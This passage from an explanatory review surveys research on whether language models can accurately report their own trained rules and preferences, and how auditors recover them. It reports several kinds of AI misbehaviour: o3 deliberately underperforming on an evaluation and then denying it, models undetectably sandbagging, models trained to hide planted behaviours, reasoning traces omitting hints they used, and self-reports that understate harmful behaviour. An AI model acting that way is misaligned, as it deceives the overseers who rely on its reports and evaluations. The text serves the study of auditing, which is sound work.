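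GPT-3 was also trained to apply ten of the rules with over 90% accuracy, including on inputs designed to trick it, but it didn't state the rule correctly in any of 200 tests. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero for seven of the ten rules. These models are old, and GPT-4's better result doesn't establish self-knowledge, because its prompt included labelled examples from which anyone could have worked out the rule.

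Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out that explanation. They invented 100 shoppers, each of whom always made the same kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Every choice depended on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. The shopper took the option with the higher weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per shopper without showing them the weights.

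They then asked the models to make new choices and, in separate conversations, to report how much weight they gave each attribute. Because training didn't instill the intended weights exactly, the researchers estimated the models' actual weights from the new choices and compared the models' reports with those estimates.

| Correlation with the weights estimated from the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
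|---|---|---|
| The planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the same model before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The trained model's reports after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models' near-zero scores show that common sense can't explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. It means the reports put two attributes in the right order roughly two-thirds of the time, rising to about three-quarters after practice. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

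Models can also describe broader tendencies that training gave them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). The model trained on risky choices described its tendency correctly in every test answer. Models that had learned to write insecure code did so in 82% to 85% of answers, and models that had learned to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word did so in 56% to 72%.

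### Whether self-reports need inside information

Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of this effect by adding a single fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the model's activations. The model may therefore be describing its preferences without examining its own choices. A vector that pushes it towards risk in general would make it both take the gamble and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier version of the vector result to support the opposite view, that such self-descriptions come at least partly from introspection.

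Researchers usually settle this by testing for *privileged access*, meaning information about the model that an outsider with the same evidence doesn't have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. It reports that when Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, the model did better than a second one trained on records of that behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a model generally learns to explain its own workings better than a different model does, even a more capable one.

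According to the same survey, however, Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. They usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. A different model reading the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

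*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of evidence for introspection. One kind comes from experiments in which researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, and the model learns from examples to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

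The other experiment tests whether a model detects when researchers alter its activations. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt was unusual. Four open-weight models often mistook these for altered activations, so they may have been detecting that something was odd rather than monitoring themselves. Neither criticism applies directly to the shopping experiment, which Singh and colleagues say has strong controls against guessing from the input. But like Plunkett and colleagues, they point out that the models in that experiment may have been reporting stored knowledge instead of observing their decisions.

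Someone who only wants to recover a rule may care less about how the model knows it than about whether asking the model improves on asking about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with 12 model configurations and nine sets of behavioural tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking policies. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

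| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Averaging how other models behaved gave a correlation of 0.53, without asking the model itself anything. Larger models predicted AI behaviour better but showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

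This can't be because models all behave alike. On the tests of policy violations by agents, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measured variation was specific to the model. With the exact questions, models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour on these tests better than their answers about AI in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted it just as well or better, so the advantage probably didn't come from self-knowledge.

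The shopping experiment gave a more favourable result partly because it trained each preference on dozens of consistent choices. The preference weights were also random, so the model could not have guessed them from a general theory of AI assistants. The two studies are compatible if a model can report some of what training has strongly taught it but otherwise describes a typical assistant. In that case, a plausible self-description may contain little information about the particular model.

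### Published rules as an answer key

A developer's published rules are easy to compare with a model's behaviour, but they are a less reliable answer key than planted rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for cases where the written rules conflict or don't cover the situation. They had language models write over 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

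Twelve models answered each request. Claude Opus 4 then scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, and kept requests where it reached 1.5 for at least one of the two values. Six models scoring 2 and six scoring 5 would just meet this threshold. This method focuses on the most informative cases, as does the learner that asks about sequences on which two candidate machines differ.

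Three other language models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The table counts an answer as flagged if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

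If five models give quite different answers and all seem to break the rules, the rules may be flawed. In one case, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

In other cases, the written rules were too loose to distinguish between very different answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed all of the answers. If one model consistently offers alternatives and another doesn't, each follows a rule that researchers can recover by questioning it, but they can't use the Model Spec to confirm or refute that rule.

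The judges also disagreed about what the Model Spec requires. A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged it non-compliant because leaving out established science made it less accurate. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant and o3 flagged 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers.

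When a recovered rule doesn't match a published one, the questioner may have recovered the wrong rule, the model may not comply with the published one, the published rules may conflict, or the judge may have misread them. Testing with rules that experimenters planted in the model removes most of this ambiguity, because the experimenters know which rules they were trying to plant.

### When being questioned changes the answer

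All these checks assume that the model behaves under questioning as it does elsewhere. Suppose we add whether the request looks like a test as an eleventh feature in the earlier refusal example, and the chatbot refuses certain medical requests only if they look like tests. If every question the researcher sends looks like a test, the ten-question method will perfectly recover the chatbot's rule for tests but reveal nothing about its rule for ordinary users. Repeating the questions won't help, since this is a persistent error. The researcher needs records of ordinary use, or questions that the model can't distinguish from ordinary requests.

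There is evidence that models can answer strategically. Cywiński and colleagues cite a 2025 report that o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional evaluation and then denied it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Taylor, Black and colleagues, in which investigators who could only exchange text with models couldn't tell which were deliberately underperforming. These results don't show how often strategic answering affects ordinary questions about rules and preferences.

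A model may also have learned a set way of describing itself. Before the AuditBench models were trained not to confess, they often admitted their planted behaviours when asked. Afterwards they rarely did, though they still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model. The training changed what they said about their behaviour much more than the behaviour itself. This is a reason not to treat a chatbot's standard statement that it has no preferences or biases as evidence about its choices.

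Models' self-reports also tend to be too favourable. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In one set of tests, the rates that models directly reported for themselves were 42 points below the measured rates.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true without saying which, so that they can admit something embarrassing without being identified. It uncovered no hidden admissions where the direct questions had failed, which suggests that the models didn't know their own rates, not that they were hiding them. But a model may not respond to deniability as a person does.

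Pressing a model to be honest can make it confess to faults it doesn't have. This often happened when Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to encourage honesty, and the investigator followed the false leads. An auditor examining a commercial model would have had no list of the model's actual faults to show that the confessions were false.

The questioner also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of reasoning traces.

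### How planted rules differ from ordinary ones

Planted rules may be unusually easy to find, because short, specialised training can leave a clear trace in a model's activations. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues got unrealistically good results from reading the Taboo model's activations because they had trained it on little besides the game. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. They expect secrets that emerge over long training to be more spread out and harder to extract.

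Experimenters also tend to plant rules that fit in a sentence, and their investigators know there is a rule to find. An ordinary model's behaviour may have no short description. Weiss and colleagues suspected this was true of their email network.

In one respect, though, the planted behaviours are probably harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its fondness for goblins. A habit that a model displays openly and was not trained to hide might be easier to recover than anything in AuditBench. The way of planting a behaviour and the training against confession together changed the success rate by more than a factor of two, so no single figure from such a benchmark can be applied to an ordinary model.

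Plunkett and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between reports of planted weights and reports of weights the models already had. They also asked their models to choose for 100 shoppers who hadn't appeared in training, so the weights came from the models' existing ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Before any practice in reporting, the models' reports had correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 with these weights, only slightly below the 0.54 and 0.50 for planted ones. Practice in reporting planted weights raised the correlations for the existing weights to 0.71 and 0.70. This is encouraging, but the existing weights weren't random, so common sense about shoppers could account for part of the accuracy.

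Even when experimenters train rules into a model, their list of its rules can be incomplete. Llama 3.3 already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit because it wasn't on the list. The model may also learn a slightly different rule from the one intended. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with a perfect score on "contains the word 'lizard'" might really be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", since no test includes the made-up word "zyrpluk".

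Habits that nobody planted on purpose, but that developers have already traced to a cause, could provide a more natural test. One example is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Researchers who don't know about the habit could question the affected model and try to recover both the habit and the conditions that bring it out.
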